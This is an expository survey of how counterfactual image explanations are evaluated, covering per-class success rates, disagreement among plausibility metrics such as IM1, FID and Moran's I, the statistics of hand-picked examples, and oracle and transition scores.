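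The Wachter-style search did slightly worse than PIECE on the lenient measure and more than twice as well on the strict one. For images where it reached at least one target class, it reached about seven of the nine on average, compared with about three for PIECE. Software differences may explain much of this pattern. The search failed on almost every image for one of the six MNIST networks, a network that Kareem and colleagues had converted from another file format. They also had to build separate copies of most networks for different software libraries, and on CIFAR-10 the accuracy of these copies differed by up to 5.3 percentage points, so the explainers were not always explaining the same classifier.

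PIECE's success on MNIST also depended strongly on the pair of classes. With timeouts counted as failures, it turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, but a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. With timeouts excluded, the rates were 78% and 17%, so the time limit explains some of the failures, but the gap between the pairs remains. Kareem and colleagues also blame failures on overly restricted searches and errors in the original code.

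They suggest that similar-looking classes are easier to swap, which fits the change from 4 to 9. But the reverse change, from 9 to 4, succeeded in only 33% of attempts, even though the digits look just as similar. They also describe 0 to 7 as a difficult change, although its rate of 31% was slightly above PIECE's average. Small differences between pairs may mean little, because the rates for changing an 8 are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that they come from only about 15 images.

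A low success rate may be due to the explainer rather than the classifier. If PIECE cannot turn a 7 into a 6, the classifier may place the two classes far apart, or the GAN may be bad at drawing the intermediate shapes. Trying the same pair with another explainer on the same network would help distinguish these possibilities.

Failed attempts can also distort image-quality scores, because researchers often compute these only on successful images. PIECE tied for the best average Moran's I on MNIST, 0.70, but that average covers only the attempts that worked, about a quarter of the total, and these were probably the easier ones. Jeanneret and colleagues had a similar problem with DiVE, whose published settings changed the smile label for only 44.6% of images. When they let it search for longer, the success rate rose to 92.0%, but FID worsened from 29.4 to 36.8. The added images may have been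 harder cases, or the longer search may have altered all the images more.

### Do plausibility measures rank the images alike?

Kareem and colleagues also checked whether different plausibility measures agree. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if neither shows an overall tendency to rise or fall with the other, and −1 if one is the reverse. Their "implausibility" measure uses structural similarity to real images of the target class instead of a distance, so higher values are better, despite the name.

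| Measures compared | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Sign if they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| IM1 and "implausibility" | 0.014 | −0.066 | Negative |
| Moran's I and "implausibility" | 0.262 | 0.17 | Positive |

Lower IM1 scores are better, so agreement with "implausibility" would produce a negative correlation. The correlation on MNIST is positive and practically zero. It is statistically significant (p = 0.037) only because the comparison covers 22,877 images. The correlation on CIFAR-10 is negative, as expected, but also tiny.

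Moran's I agrees somewhat better with structural similarity, but Kareem and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prototype method. On MNIST, its images scored far below the others on both measures, with an average structural similarity of 0.14, compared with 0.50 to 0.57 for the other methods, and the lowest Moran's I. Two measures that both give one method unusually low scores will correlate even if they disagree about all the other images. The prototype method had the best average IM1, however, possibly because its search relies on an autoencoder, as IM1 does.

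On CIFAR-10, the average structural similarity was between −0.007 and 0.011 for every explainer. Photographs of ships differ so much in position and background that even a convincing ship will rarely match the others window by window. The measure barely distinguished the explainers on these images, so its weak correlations there are poor evidence against IM1 or Moran's I. The MNIST results are more worrying, because researchers could change which explainer appears most plausible by choosing a different measure.

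### Papers that show one target per image

The main figure in Sevellec and colleagues' paper shows five originals from each data set, each with one target class. Such a figure can show that an explainer keeps the slant of a digit or the colour of a car, but not whether it would do equally well with the other eight targets or whether it makes the same edit for all of them. CounterFlow's validity is 99.6% on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10, so its counterfactuals for most other targets would probably also get the right label. Most of PIECE's attempts on MNIST fail, which is its most important result there, and a figure with one successful target per image would hide this.

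Showing only some targets can be reasonable, because people rarely ask why a classifier labelled a photograph "cheetah" and not "teapot", and no paper could print all 999 alternatives for an ImageNet photograph. Väth and colleagues tried 11 targets for each of 300 photographs but based most of their evaluation on "ideal" pairs, in which the target is the class that Augustin and colleagues had identified as most relevant to the original. Such pairs can support a claim about similar classes, but not a claim that the explainer works for any target a user might choose.

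If a dataset has ten classes, authors can support the broader claim by showing counterfactuals for all nine target classes for a few images, leaving a blank space for each failure, and reporting the success rate for every pair of classes. If it has a thousand, they can choose some target classes at random and report those results separately from the results for similar classes.

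## How much can a few hand-picked examples establish?

A *hand-picked example* is one that the authors chose to show after seeing the results. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. One in three relied only on anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that look convincing. 58% included a quantitative evaluation, and 22% tested the method on people. Fewer than a quarter of those user studies, roughly 16 papers, involved domain experts. The share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

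These numbers don't measure how many papers print hand-picked examples. Some papers in the anecdotal third may have used randomly chosen examples, and many papers with good measurements also print hand-picked ones. Nauta and colleagues also left out appendices, where authors sometimes report further tests.

A newer count gives a much lower figure for tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI". They kept the 253 in which "human", "user" or a similar word came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people then read each paper to check for a test of the method on people. They found one in 128 papers, or 0.7% of the 18,254.

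This figure is only a lower limit on the share of all papers that test their methods on people, although the title presents it as the share itself. The search terms did not include "user study" or "participants", so the search could have missed papers whose abstracts used those words. Suh and colleagues say that even if their search had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%. The 22% from the conference papers is probably a better guide to papers that introduce a method, because reviewers read those papers rather than relying on words in the abstract.

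Both counts cover explanation methods in general, with no separate figure for counterfactual images. Delaney and colleagues found only three papers with informative user tests of counterfactuals on images. Väth and colleagues warn that evaluation in this area often consists of inspecting individual examples.

### Where selection enters

Authors who prepare a figure can choose at five points:

- *The image.* A 7 whose top is already nearly closed is easier to turn into a 9.
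- *The class pair.* Some pairs of classes are several times easier to swap than others.
- *The random seed.* This number fixes the random noise that makes one run differ from another.
- *The settings.* Authors can adjust the number of steps or the strength of the guidance until an image looks right.
- *The baseline's example.* Authors can show the images on which a rival method did worst.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, offer a formal definition that covers some of these choices. For an input x, they collect every explanation that the available classifiers f and explanation methods A can produce:

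$$\mathcal E(x)=\{A_f(x)\mid f\in\mathcal F,\ A\in\mathcal A\}$$

An explanation is cherry-picked if a utility function, such as closeness to the original, does not rank it first. A fixed rule breaks ties, and each random seed counts as a separate method. Authors who say they show the closest valid image but print a prettier one are therefore cherry-picking, even if they don't mean to mislead anyone.

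The definition is narrower than the everyday meaning. It applies to one input at a time, so it doesn't cover authors who choose the easiest digits or the baseline's worst failures. It also excludes authors who run fifty seeds and print the top-ranked result, although that image is weak evidence of what a user would get from a single run.

The experiments in the same paper use tabular data, but they show how hard selection is to detect. The task is to explain a classifier of data about adults without revealing that it responds to three sensitive features: sex, relationship and marital status. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, averaging each run over 500 people. One run in each pair could change any feature, and the other could not change the sensitive ones. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it scored better on a standard quality measure while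 hiding the classifier's response to sensitive features, which an auditor would want to see.

Checking a few cases may not reveal deception either. In another test, a provider claimed to choose the explanation that changed the fewest features but secretly avoided changing sensitive ones. The first ten cases were consistent with the claim, and the deception showed in only eight of the first 100. Ten cases drawn at random from those 100 would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

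### The arithmetic of choosing

Suppose that 10% of an explainer's outputs are good, meaning that they get the target label and convince whoever judges them. If the authors show six outputs drawn at random, the chance that all six are good is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. But if they produce 100 outputs and choose six, they only need the pool to contain at least six good ones:

$$P(\text{at least }6)=1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}0.1^k\,0.9^{100-k}\approx 0.94$$

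An explainer that fails nine times out of ten has about a 94% chance of producing at least six good images in 100 independent attempts, enough to fill a figure. A reader who doesn't know how the authors chose the images cannot tell from the figure whether the explainer usually fails or almost never does.

Even if the original images are chosen at random, authors can still cherry-pick results by choosing the seed. If each run has an independent 10% chance of producing a good output, twenty runs on one image will produce at least one 88% of the time. For six random images with twenty runs each, the chance of getting a good output for every image is 0.88⁶, or about 46%.

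Selection can also make one of two equally good methods look better. If each succeeds on half of all images, independently of the other, then among 100 images there will be about 25 on which only the first succeeds and about 25 on which only the second does. A paper on either method could print six rows in which that method always wins.

Random examples are much more informative. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent outputs are all good is pⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the lowest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect row:

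$$p^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=0.05^{1/n}$$

If all six outputs succeed, we can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is above about 61%. At any lower rate, six successes out of six would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Random outputs, all good | Success rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 6 | above 61% |
| 20 | above 86% |
| 59 | above 95% |
| 299 | above 99% |

If 17 of 20 random outputs are good, the same kind of calculation puts the rate above about 66%, so twenty examples with three failures support a stronger claim than six flawless ones. The outputs must come from different originals, though, because twenty good results on one easy digit mostly reflect how easy that digit is.

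Hand-picked examples can still be informative when some of them are bad. If a figure shows the best six of 100 outputs and one of the six is bad, the pool contained at most five good ones, so the method's success rate is probably no higher than about 10%. Readers need the pool size to make this inference, and figure captions rarely give it.

### Examples and hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relies too heavily on intuition. They say researchers too often assume, without testing, that an explanation method accurately represents the network and that the examples shown represent the phenomenon they are meant to illustrate. Pictures make both assumptions easy to overlook, because a striking image makes people feel strongly that they understand, whether or not it is accurate. They advise being more sceptical the more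 intuitive an explanation feels.

Their remedy is to state *falsifiable* hypotheses, meaning that some possible result could prove them wrong. They regard "such an example exists" as technically falsifiable but weak, because showing that something exists does little to show that it matters. In one of their cases, Radford and colleagues had found that a single neuron in a text-predicting network tracked whether the text was positive or negative, which looked like an important discovery. When Donnelly and Roegiest disabled the neuron, the network detected sentiment almost as well as before.

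The same steps can strengthen a claim about counterfactual images. In the earlier example of scanned documents, an explainer turned a scientific article into a government tender by replacing its equations with headings. The claim that equations matter to this classifier is too vague to test, while the claim that some article's label changes when its equations disappear can be confirmed with one hand-picked page. A better hypothesis is that deleting equations from randomly chosen articles lowers the classifier's confidence more than deleting equally large blocks of ordinary text. Adding a competing prediction strengthens it further. If the classifier relies on page layout instead, replacing the equations with grey boxes of the same size should hardly affect its confidence.

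Leavitt and Morcos consider intuition essential for finding such hypotheses and do not want researchers to give it up. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adopts their standard and argues that methods that intervene on a network appear to meet it better. It adds that current work still falls short, because a claim useful for debugging needs predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure.

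### What visual appeal concealed in heat maps

The best-known evidence for these worries comes from heat maps, another kind of explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on what a photograph classifier had learned. They used the same kind of test as *GANMEX*, replacing the classifier's weights with random values in 17 stages, beginning at the output.

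Maps built directly from the classifier's gradients changed substantially, as did those from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, stayed the same even after the researchers had destroyed everything the network had learned. In maps from two other methods, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original almost immediately.

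A simple calculation explains the surviving outline. These two methods roughly multiply each pixel's value by its gradient:

$$E(x)=x\odot\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

The black background of a handwritten digit has the value 0, so multiplying it by the gradient always gives 0. Only the strokes can have nonzero values, so the map looks like a digit even if the gradients are random.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a network could reach high training accuracy only by memorising them. Several methods still produced maps that followed the shape of the digit, and the researchers thought an analyst could mistake some of these maps for legitimate explanations. They also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heat maps.

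Binder, Weber and colleagues later disputed how much the randomisation test can show, in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022). They point out that a method producing pure noise would get an excellent score, because the test often compares maps by structural similarity and two unrelated noise patterns have almost none. They also found that randomising a layer can leave much of a network's behaviour intact, so an accurate heat map should stay partly the same. When they covered parts of the image and measured how the output changed, Guided Backpropagation, which fails the randomisation test, did better than several gradient methods.

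These are good reasons not to rank methods by this test alone, but they don't justify judging by eye. The edge detector still produces convincing maps without using a classifier, and Binder and colleagues themselves say that visual comparison is not objective enough.

The finding applies only partly to counterfactual images. Anyone with access to the classifier can run a counterfactual image through it and check the label, which is not possible with a heat map. But the generator may still make the image appealing, much as the edges of a photograph make a heat map look sensible. Even randomly chosen beautiful images are therefore weak evidence about the classifier.

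### What a chosen example can do

One example can be enough to settle a claim. If someone says that a classifier never confuses ladybirds with weevils, a single ladybird labelled "weevil" proves them wrong, however long the researchers searched for it. Similarly, Hinns and colleagues note that one better-ranked explanation is enough to prove cherry-picking, while ruling it out can mean checking every explanation the method could have produced.

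A chosen example can also suggest a hypothesis. The human hands that appeared in pictures of tench led to a testable idea about the training photographs, and a random sample might have contained fewer clear cases. Chosen examples are useful for teaching too, because a reader learns what an explainer does more quickly from one clear example of a 7 changed into a 9 than from twenty random digits. This misleads nobody if the caption says that the authors chose the clearest case.

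None of these uses gives an error rate or a success rate. The ladybird shows that the error can happen, but not whether it happens in one photograph in ten or one in a million, which would call for different responses. Similarly, one convincing 9 shows that the explainer can draw a 9, but doesn't show that it usually will.

### Better ways to choose what to show

The simplest improvement is to draw examples at random under a rule fixed before anyone sees the results. A rule for MNIST might be to take the first twenty test images, use the next digit up as the target class (with 0 following 9), set the seed to 0 and print every result. The rule has to be fixed beforehand because authors can also select among random draws. If an explainer works half the time, all six images in a random row will be good only 1.6% of the time. But authors who draw fifty such rows will get at least one perfect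 row more than half the time, and could truthfully say that its images were drawn at random.

Random rows tend to miss rare failures. If 2% of outputs are badly broken, twenty random examples will contain none of them about two thirds of the time. Authors can therefore add a second row showing the best, median and worst outputs by some score. This follows Leavitt and Morcos, who recommend showing where an example lies in the distribution of the measured quantity. If the score is closeness to the original image, the "best" output may be an almost unchanged copy, so authors should name the score in advance and include outputs that missed the target class.

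Examples of failures are most useful when reported with the total number of attempts. Three good images beside three bad ones could come from an explainer that fails half the time or from one that fails once in a thousand attempts. Readers can judge which is more likely from a caption such as "17 of 20 random outputs reached the target class; the other three are outlined in red." For qualities that a classifier cannot check, such as whether a 9 looks natural, someone other than the authors should count the failures.

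Authors can also release every output, so that readers can draw their own samples. This often takes little storage. For example, 10,000 MNIST images take up less than eight megabytes uncompressed. For larger collections, authors can publish the code, settings and seeds instead, as long as the explainer gives the same result each time. Hinns and colleagues recommend declaring the seeds in advance and reporting the search's computation limit, preferably as a number of steps, because a faster machine does more computation in the same time.

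Even a complete release covers only the runs that the authors disclose. They may have tried ten settings and published all the outputs from the best one, and rerunning their code would only reproduce those outputs. A public plan dated before the first run would make this selection harder to hide, because readers could compare the settings in the paper with the planned ones.

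## When do automated scores and the eye disagree?

A program can score every output of an explainer, so automated scores don't depend on hand-picked examples. But they can also be high for images that no viewer would accept. Hvilshøj and colleagues tested this in 2021 by running three explainers on three data sets and comparing what they saw in the images with the usual scores.

The first explainer follows pixel gradients, as in Wachter's search, and the second is Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method. The third, from earlier work by Hvilshøj and colleagues, uses an invertible network, which can classify an image or run backwards to produce one. This explainer shifts the network's encoding of the image until the predicted class changes, then turns the new encoding back into an image.

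This generative explainer explains its own network, while the other two explain an ordinary image classifier, so differences between the results may come from the classifiers. Hvilshøj and colleagues say they were not trying to find the best explainer. The comparison can still test the scores, because the three sets of images differ visibly in quality.

### Digits and faces

On FakeMNIST, where only a coloured strip in the corner determines the label, the generative explainer recoloured the strip and left the digit alone. It came first on every score, with an FID of 0.12 compared with 252.5 for pixel gradients and 309.95 for prototypes. An explainer that returned exact copies would also get an FID near 0, but here the FID was low because the explainer made the correct edit, which is tiny. The edit was too small to judge by eye at normal size, so Hvilshøj and colleagues magnified the corner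 in their figure.

The scores agreed less well on ordinary MNIST digits and on CelebA-HQ, celebrity photographs in which the explainers added or removed make-up. The pixel distance in the table is the sum of L1 and L2. The oracle score measures how often a separately trained classifier agrees with the explained one. Lower is better for every score except the oracle score. The scores cover only images that changed class.

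| Data | Explainer | Pixel distance | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixel gradients | 16.07 | 0.99 | 0.55 | 50.23 | 73.38% |
| MNIST | Prototypes | 42.76 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 308.43 | 37.71% |
| MNIST | Generative | 99.17 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 90.73 | 93.13% |
| CelebA-HQ | Pixel gradients | 147.04 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 205.59 | 82.82% |
| CelebA-HQ | Prototypes | 344.02 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 484.08 | 32.84% |
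| CelebA-HQ | Generative | 684.26 | 1.03 | 0.53 | 98.35 | 89.91% |

The generative explainer's images looked the most realistic on both data sets. On MNIST, the two autoencoder scores, IM1 and IM2, also ranked them first. FID instead ranked pixel gradients first, even though viewers have trouble telling which digit those images are meant to show. Hvilshøj and colleagues write that the prototype method also beat the generative one on FID, but their table shows the prototype method far behind, at 308.43.

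On faces, the pattern reversed. FID agreed with the eye, while IM1 and IM2 scores hardly differed between methods and were worst for the generative explainer. A researcher who had checked FID only on faces would have trusted it, despite its disagreement with the eye on digits. Agreement on one data set is therefore weak evidence that a metric will agree with the eye on another.

Specks may barely affect the features that FID compares, which could explain why pixel gradients scored well on MNIST. But a small pixel change does not guarantee a low FID. The prototype method's pixel distance was less than half the generative explainer's, yet its FID was more than three times as high.

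### Single images that fool a score

Hvilshøj and colleagues also looked for individual images with misleading scores. In one example, two counterfactual images are meant to turn a 7 into a 9. The one that still looks like a 7 has a pixel distance about ten times better than the one that looks like a 9.

Another example shows a 1 redrawn as a 7 and as a 0. The two look equally realistic, but the 7 gets an IM1 score twice as good. Hvilshøj and colleagues think this may be because the 0 has more white pixels, which allow more reconstruction error. They conclude that IM1 is better for comparing averages over many images than for judging a single image.

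IM2 gave a better score to an almost completely black image than to a legible 8. The metric compares reconstructions from two autoencoders, and these differ little when the image is nearly empty. Hvilshøj and colleagues found that darkening images generally improved their IM2, so an explainer could improve its score by erasing the digit.

### The same images in another pixel range

IM2 is not the only score that changes with the pixel range. IM1, FID and the oracle score also changed when Hvilshøj and colleagues rescored the same digits with newly trained networks. The table above uses the range from −0.5 to 0.5. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the results were:

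| Explainer | IM1 | 100 × IM2 | FID | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradients | 1.06 | 2.46 | 24.92 | 48.25% |
| Prototypes | 1.04 | 1.94 | 173.82 | 38.53% |
| Generative | 0.89 | 1.47 | 37.89 | 91.92% |

Part of the rise in IM2 comes from its formula, which divides by the sum of the absolute pixel values. Suppose a digit has 100 white pixels and 684 black ones. The sum is 100 if the pixel values are 0 and 1, but 392 if they are −0.5 and 0.5, because every pixel then contributes 0.5. If the autoencoders disagreed by the same amount in both cases, IM2 would be almost four times higher with values of 0 and 1.

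The best explainer on each score stayed the same in both ranges, so comparisons within one paper are fairly safe. Comparing FIDs between papers that use different ranges is as risky as comparing IM2 scores. The two IM1 scores just below 1 in one range were above 1 in the other, so a rule that accepts any image with an IM1 below 1 could accept an image in one range and reject it in the other.

The oracle score for pixel gradients fell from 73% to 48% on the same images. When Hvilshøj and colleagues trained ten evaluation networks from different random starting points, the average differences between explainers remained statistically significant for IM1, IM2 and the oracle score. All ten networks had the same architecture, so the test doesn't show whether the differences would remain significant with a different one.

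### Asking another classifier

Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the oracle score because specks that fool one classifier often fail to fool another. If an explainer has really drawn a 9, a second classifier should also see a 9. For a set C of counterfactual images, an explained classifier f and an oracle o, the score is

$$\text{Oracle}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb 1\big[f(c)=o(c)\big]$$

They describe this as the share of images that both classifiers assign to the target class, but the formula counts any image on which the classifiers agree, even if they agree on the wrong class. The choice of images affects the score even more. Väth and colleagues use the same formula but average over all images, including those that did not change class. An explainer that returned every digit unchanged would then score nearly 100%, because two good classifiers agree on almost all real digits.

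Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, use a stricter score, the *non-adversarial flip rate*:

$$NAFR=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1\big[f(x'_i)=y_t\big]\cdot\mathbb 1\big[f_{sur}(x'_i)=y_t\big]$$

Here f_sur is a second classifier, trained separately to imitate f. The product is 1 only if both classifiers give the target label, so unchanged copies and agreement on a wrong class can't raise the score.

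Both scores are still based on the assumption that specks don't transfer from one classifier to another. The high oracle score for pixel gradients on faces suggests that they sometimes do. The oracle accepted 82.82% of those images, even though they contain tiny changes that Hvilshøj and colleagues compare to adversarial attacks. One likely reason is that the oracle had the same architecture as the classifier the pixel gradients fooled, and differed mainly in its random starting point. An oracle with a different architecture would be a harder test, but it might not be enough. Bender, Kunz and colleagues point out that a pattern that fools every classifier trained on the same data would pass their own check.

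The percentage also depends on which oracle the researchers choose. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) rescored the same images with six public classifiers. One explainer, RadCF, changed the diagnosis of effusion (fluid around the lungs) in 32.0% of cases according to one classifier and 47.2% according to another. But the classifiers ranked the explainers almost identically. The average Kendall correlation between rankings was 0.949, meaning that two classifiers ordered about 97% of pairs of explainers the same way on average. Oracle scores are therefore more reliable for ranking explainers than for measuring how often each one succeeds.

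### Measuring what else changed

An oracle for the target class cannot tell whether an explainer that added make-up also changed the person's smile. For this, Hvilshøj and colleagues proposed the *Label Variation Score* (LVS). It needs data with several labels per image, and a separate oracle for each label l:

$$LVS_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}d_{JS}\big[o_l(x)\,\|\,o_l(c(x))\big]$$

The oracle o_l gives its probabilities for the original x and for the counterfactual image c(x). The Jensen–Shannon divergence d_JS measures how far apart two sets of probabilities P and Q are, by comparing each with their average M:

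$$d_{JS}(P\|Q)=\tfrac12 D_{KL}(P\|M)+\tfrac12 D_{KL}(Q\|M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

If the probability of "lipstick" rises from 0.1 to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.01. If it rises to 0.9 instead, the divergence is about 0.37. A good explainer should have a high LVS for the label it is meant to change and a low one for unrelated labels.

On FakeMNIST, one oracle classified the coloured strip and another classified the digit. The generative explainer had a high LVS for the strip and zero for the digit. The other two explainers changed the strip less effectively and also altered the digit. On faces, the generative explainer strongly affected "make-up", "lipstick" and "attractive", but had little effect on "smiling" and "high cheekbones". The prototype method had less effect than the generative explainer on every label, which suggests that its changes mainly affected the classifier it was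 explaining.

LVS is more informative than the oracle score, but someone must decide which labels ought to change together. Lipstick is part of make-up, so a rise in "lipstick" is reasonable, while a rise in "attractive" may reveal a bias in the labels. LVS also cannot detect changes to features that nobody labelled, such as the background. Because the divergence is symmetrical, removing lipstick can score as highly as adding it, so LVS doesn't show whether the change went in the intended direction.

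### Good scores for changing almost nothing

Chowdhury and colleagues compared Mirror-CFE with five other methods. They report that L1, LPIPS and FID rank the methods similarly, and that methods scoring better on these three tend to score worse on validity. The table shows their MNIST results. "After blur" is the share of images that the classifier assigns to the target class after a slight blur removes fine noise. The two Mirror-CFE rows show results for the first image on the path that changes class and for the image at the end of the path.

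| Method | L1 | LPIPS | FID | Validity | After blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 0.08 | 0.15 | 1.96 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| CEM | 0.32 | 0.06 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Mirror-CFE, first change | 0.16 | 0.17 | 3.25 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Mirror-CFE, end of path | 0.26 | 0.33 | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| C3LT | 0.17 | 0.25 | 8.95 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| PGD | 0.42 | 0.31 | 15.62 | 1.00 | 0.74 |
| ExpGAN | 0.25 | 0.31 | 26.22 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

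L1, LPIPS and FID agree less here than Chowdhury and colleagues suggest. CEM has the best LPIPS but the second-worst L1. Across the seven rows, Spearman's correlation between L1 and LPIPS is only about 0.3, compared with about 0.9 on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images.

REVISE and CEM have the two best FIDs, and each has the best score on one of the distance metrics. They also found no counterfactual for 10% and 17% of the MNIST images. Chowdhury and colleagues think these methods may have scored well by producing adversarial examples. But an adversarial example has to fool the classifier, and only 2% or 3% of the images they produced reached the target class. A simpler explanation is that most were failed attempts that stayed close to their originals.

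The conflict with validity on MNIST also comes entirely from those two methods, since all the others have a validity of 1.00. Among those others, Mirror-CFE's first changed image has the best L1 and LPIPS and nearly the best FID. A counterfactual can therefore be both valid and close to the original image, and including failures in a score exaggerates the conflict.

Chowdhury and colleagues' experiments on CelebA-HQ include an even clearer case. They built a version of Mirror-CFE that passes most of the original image straight through. It beat the complete method on L1 (0.07 against 0.08), LPIPS (0.02 against 0.05) and FID (4.20 against 8.97), but its validity was 0.03, compared with 0.94 for the complete method.

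The blur test also has faults. For REVISE, the share of images in the target class rose from 2% to 15% after blurring, so the blur itself changed some labels. When Chowdhury and colleagues looked at the first changed images for clothing and blood cells, they called most of their examples adversarial, although 99% of such images kept the target label after blurring. Blurring removes fine specks, but a faint change spread smoothly over the image can survive it.

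*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) prevents failures from earning good distance scores by combining the two requirements. An image succeeds only if its class changes and its distance from the original is below a threshold t:

$$S_t(x,x')=\mathbb 1\big[f(x')\ne f(x)\ \text{and}\ d(x,x')<t\big]$$

This excludes unchanged copies, but the choice of distance still matters. In the earlier example of the handwritten 7, the L2 distance was about 4.5 for the closing stroke and 1.4 for the invisible specks. With a threshold of 2, the specks would pass and the stroke would fail.

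Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* that FID is too low for counterfactual images because they share most of their pixels with the originals. To correct for this, they also report *split FID* (sFID), which divides the originals and the counterfactuals into two halves and compares each half of the counterfactuals with the originals from the other half. This way, no counterfactual is compared with a set that contains its own original. They average the results over ten random splits.

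The correction reversed the ranking of two diffusion explainers on the task of changing a smile. ACE had a much better FID than DiME (5.9 against 15.8) but a worse sFID (38.20 against 26.79). ACE's FID was probably low partly because it left most of each photograph unchanged. This keeps the image close to the original, which is an advantage, but FID is supposed to measure realism.

### Comparing curves instead of single scores

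Ntrougkas, Mezaris and Patras (2026) argue in *Counter-DECEIVR* that neither higher nor lower values of FID, LPIPS and structural similarity (SSIM) are always better for counterfactuals. No measured difference from the original means the explainer has done nothing, while a very large one means it has destroyed the image. The best value lies somewhere in between, and an explainer can shift its scores by editing more or less strongly.

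Counter-DECEIVR is an explainer for deepfake detectors, which classify a face as real or manipulated. It uses a pretrained flow model to alter a manipulated face until the detector classifies it as real. A heat map from the detector concentrates the edits on the regions that influenced the detector's decision.

To measure how efficiently an edit changes the decision, Ntrougkas and colleagues use *Counterfactual Transition* (COUT). They rank pixels by how much they changed, then copy them from the counterfactual into the original in T = 10 steps, starting with the largest changes. If f_k(t) is the detector's score for class k after step t, the average score along the way is

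$$AUPC_k=\frac1T\left[\tfrac12 f_k(0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}f_k(t)+\tfrac12 f_k(T)\right]$$

COUT is this average for the target class minus the average for the original class. Suppose the detector's output switches from 100% "fake" to 100% "real". If it switches at the first step, COUT is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If it switches only at the last step, COUT is −0.90, although the final image is equally valid.

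Qiao and colleagues report that DiME changed the smile label in 90% of cases but had a COUT of −0.28. They take this as a sign that the classifier had little confidence in the new label. The negative score could also mean that the label changed late, after most of the edit was in place.

Ntrougkas and colleagues run each explainer at several editing strengths and plot COUT against FID. This gives each explainer a curve, and the better explainer has a higher COUT at the same FID. Comparing curves is fairer than comparing one setting of each, because authors could choose a cautious setting for their own method and an aggressive one for a rival. Counter-DECEIVR's curve was above the others over almost the whole range, though DISC came close at low FID for one detector and data set.

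Their table of single results is less convincing. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest COUT among those with an FID between 10 and 30. With one detector, Counter-DECEIVR had a COUT of 0.754 at an FID of 20.75, and a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model had 0.729 at 19.37. The difference in COUT is small and might come from a slightly stronger edit.

This automated comparison also depends on visual judgement, because Ntrougkas and colleagues chose the FID range whose images showed a visible edit while keeping the person recognisable. At stronger settings, the explainer removed one person's glasses, which they attribute to what the flow model had learned about faces rather than to the evidence the detector used. Their range seems reasonable for faces, but the best amount of change depends on the classifier. On FakeMNIST, for example, an explainer that made visible edits would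 have given the wrong answer.

### Working out which side is wrong

Some disagreements arise because the metric is flawed. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) computes FID for animal faces twice, once with an ordinary feature network and once with an adversarially robust one. REVISE's FID was 18.5 with the ordinary network and 50.1 with the robust one, while the paper's own method, PCG, scored 8.3 and 9.1. Zaher and colleagues had judged examples of REVISE's images adversarial by eye, so the robust FID matched their visual judgment. The robust network also changed the ranking. REVISE did better than another method, VSGD, on ordinary FID (18.5 against 23.5) but worse on the robust version (50.1 against 46.7).

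This explanation is plausible because the kind of specks that fool an ordinary classifier can also fool an ordinary feature network. But PCG searches for images that are close together in the features of a robust network, so a score based on a robust network may be biased towards it. Zaher and colleagues scored the images with a different robust network, which reduces this problem but does not remove it, because adversarially trained networks may share biases. This caution does not apply to the almost black image with a good IM2, since anyone can see that it contains no digit.

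In other cases, the viewer is wrong. Ntrougkas and colleagues note that deepfake detectors often rely on fine traces that people cannot see. A counterfactual image that removed only those traces would look unchanged, and a viewer might dismiss it as a failure even though it showed what the detector used.

An edit can also look convincing but fail to change the classifier's decision. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tested explainers on a classifier for blond hair that also relied on whether the face looked male or female. Their explainer, DiDAE, changes one of these features at a time, and its edits usually looked right. But when only the hair changed, the person's apparent sex still favoured the original label, and the classifier changed its decision about half the time. A viewer who saw a convincing change of hair colour would expect the label to change every time.

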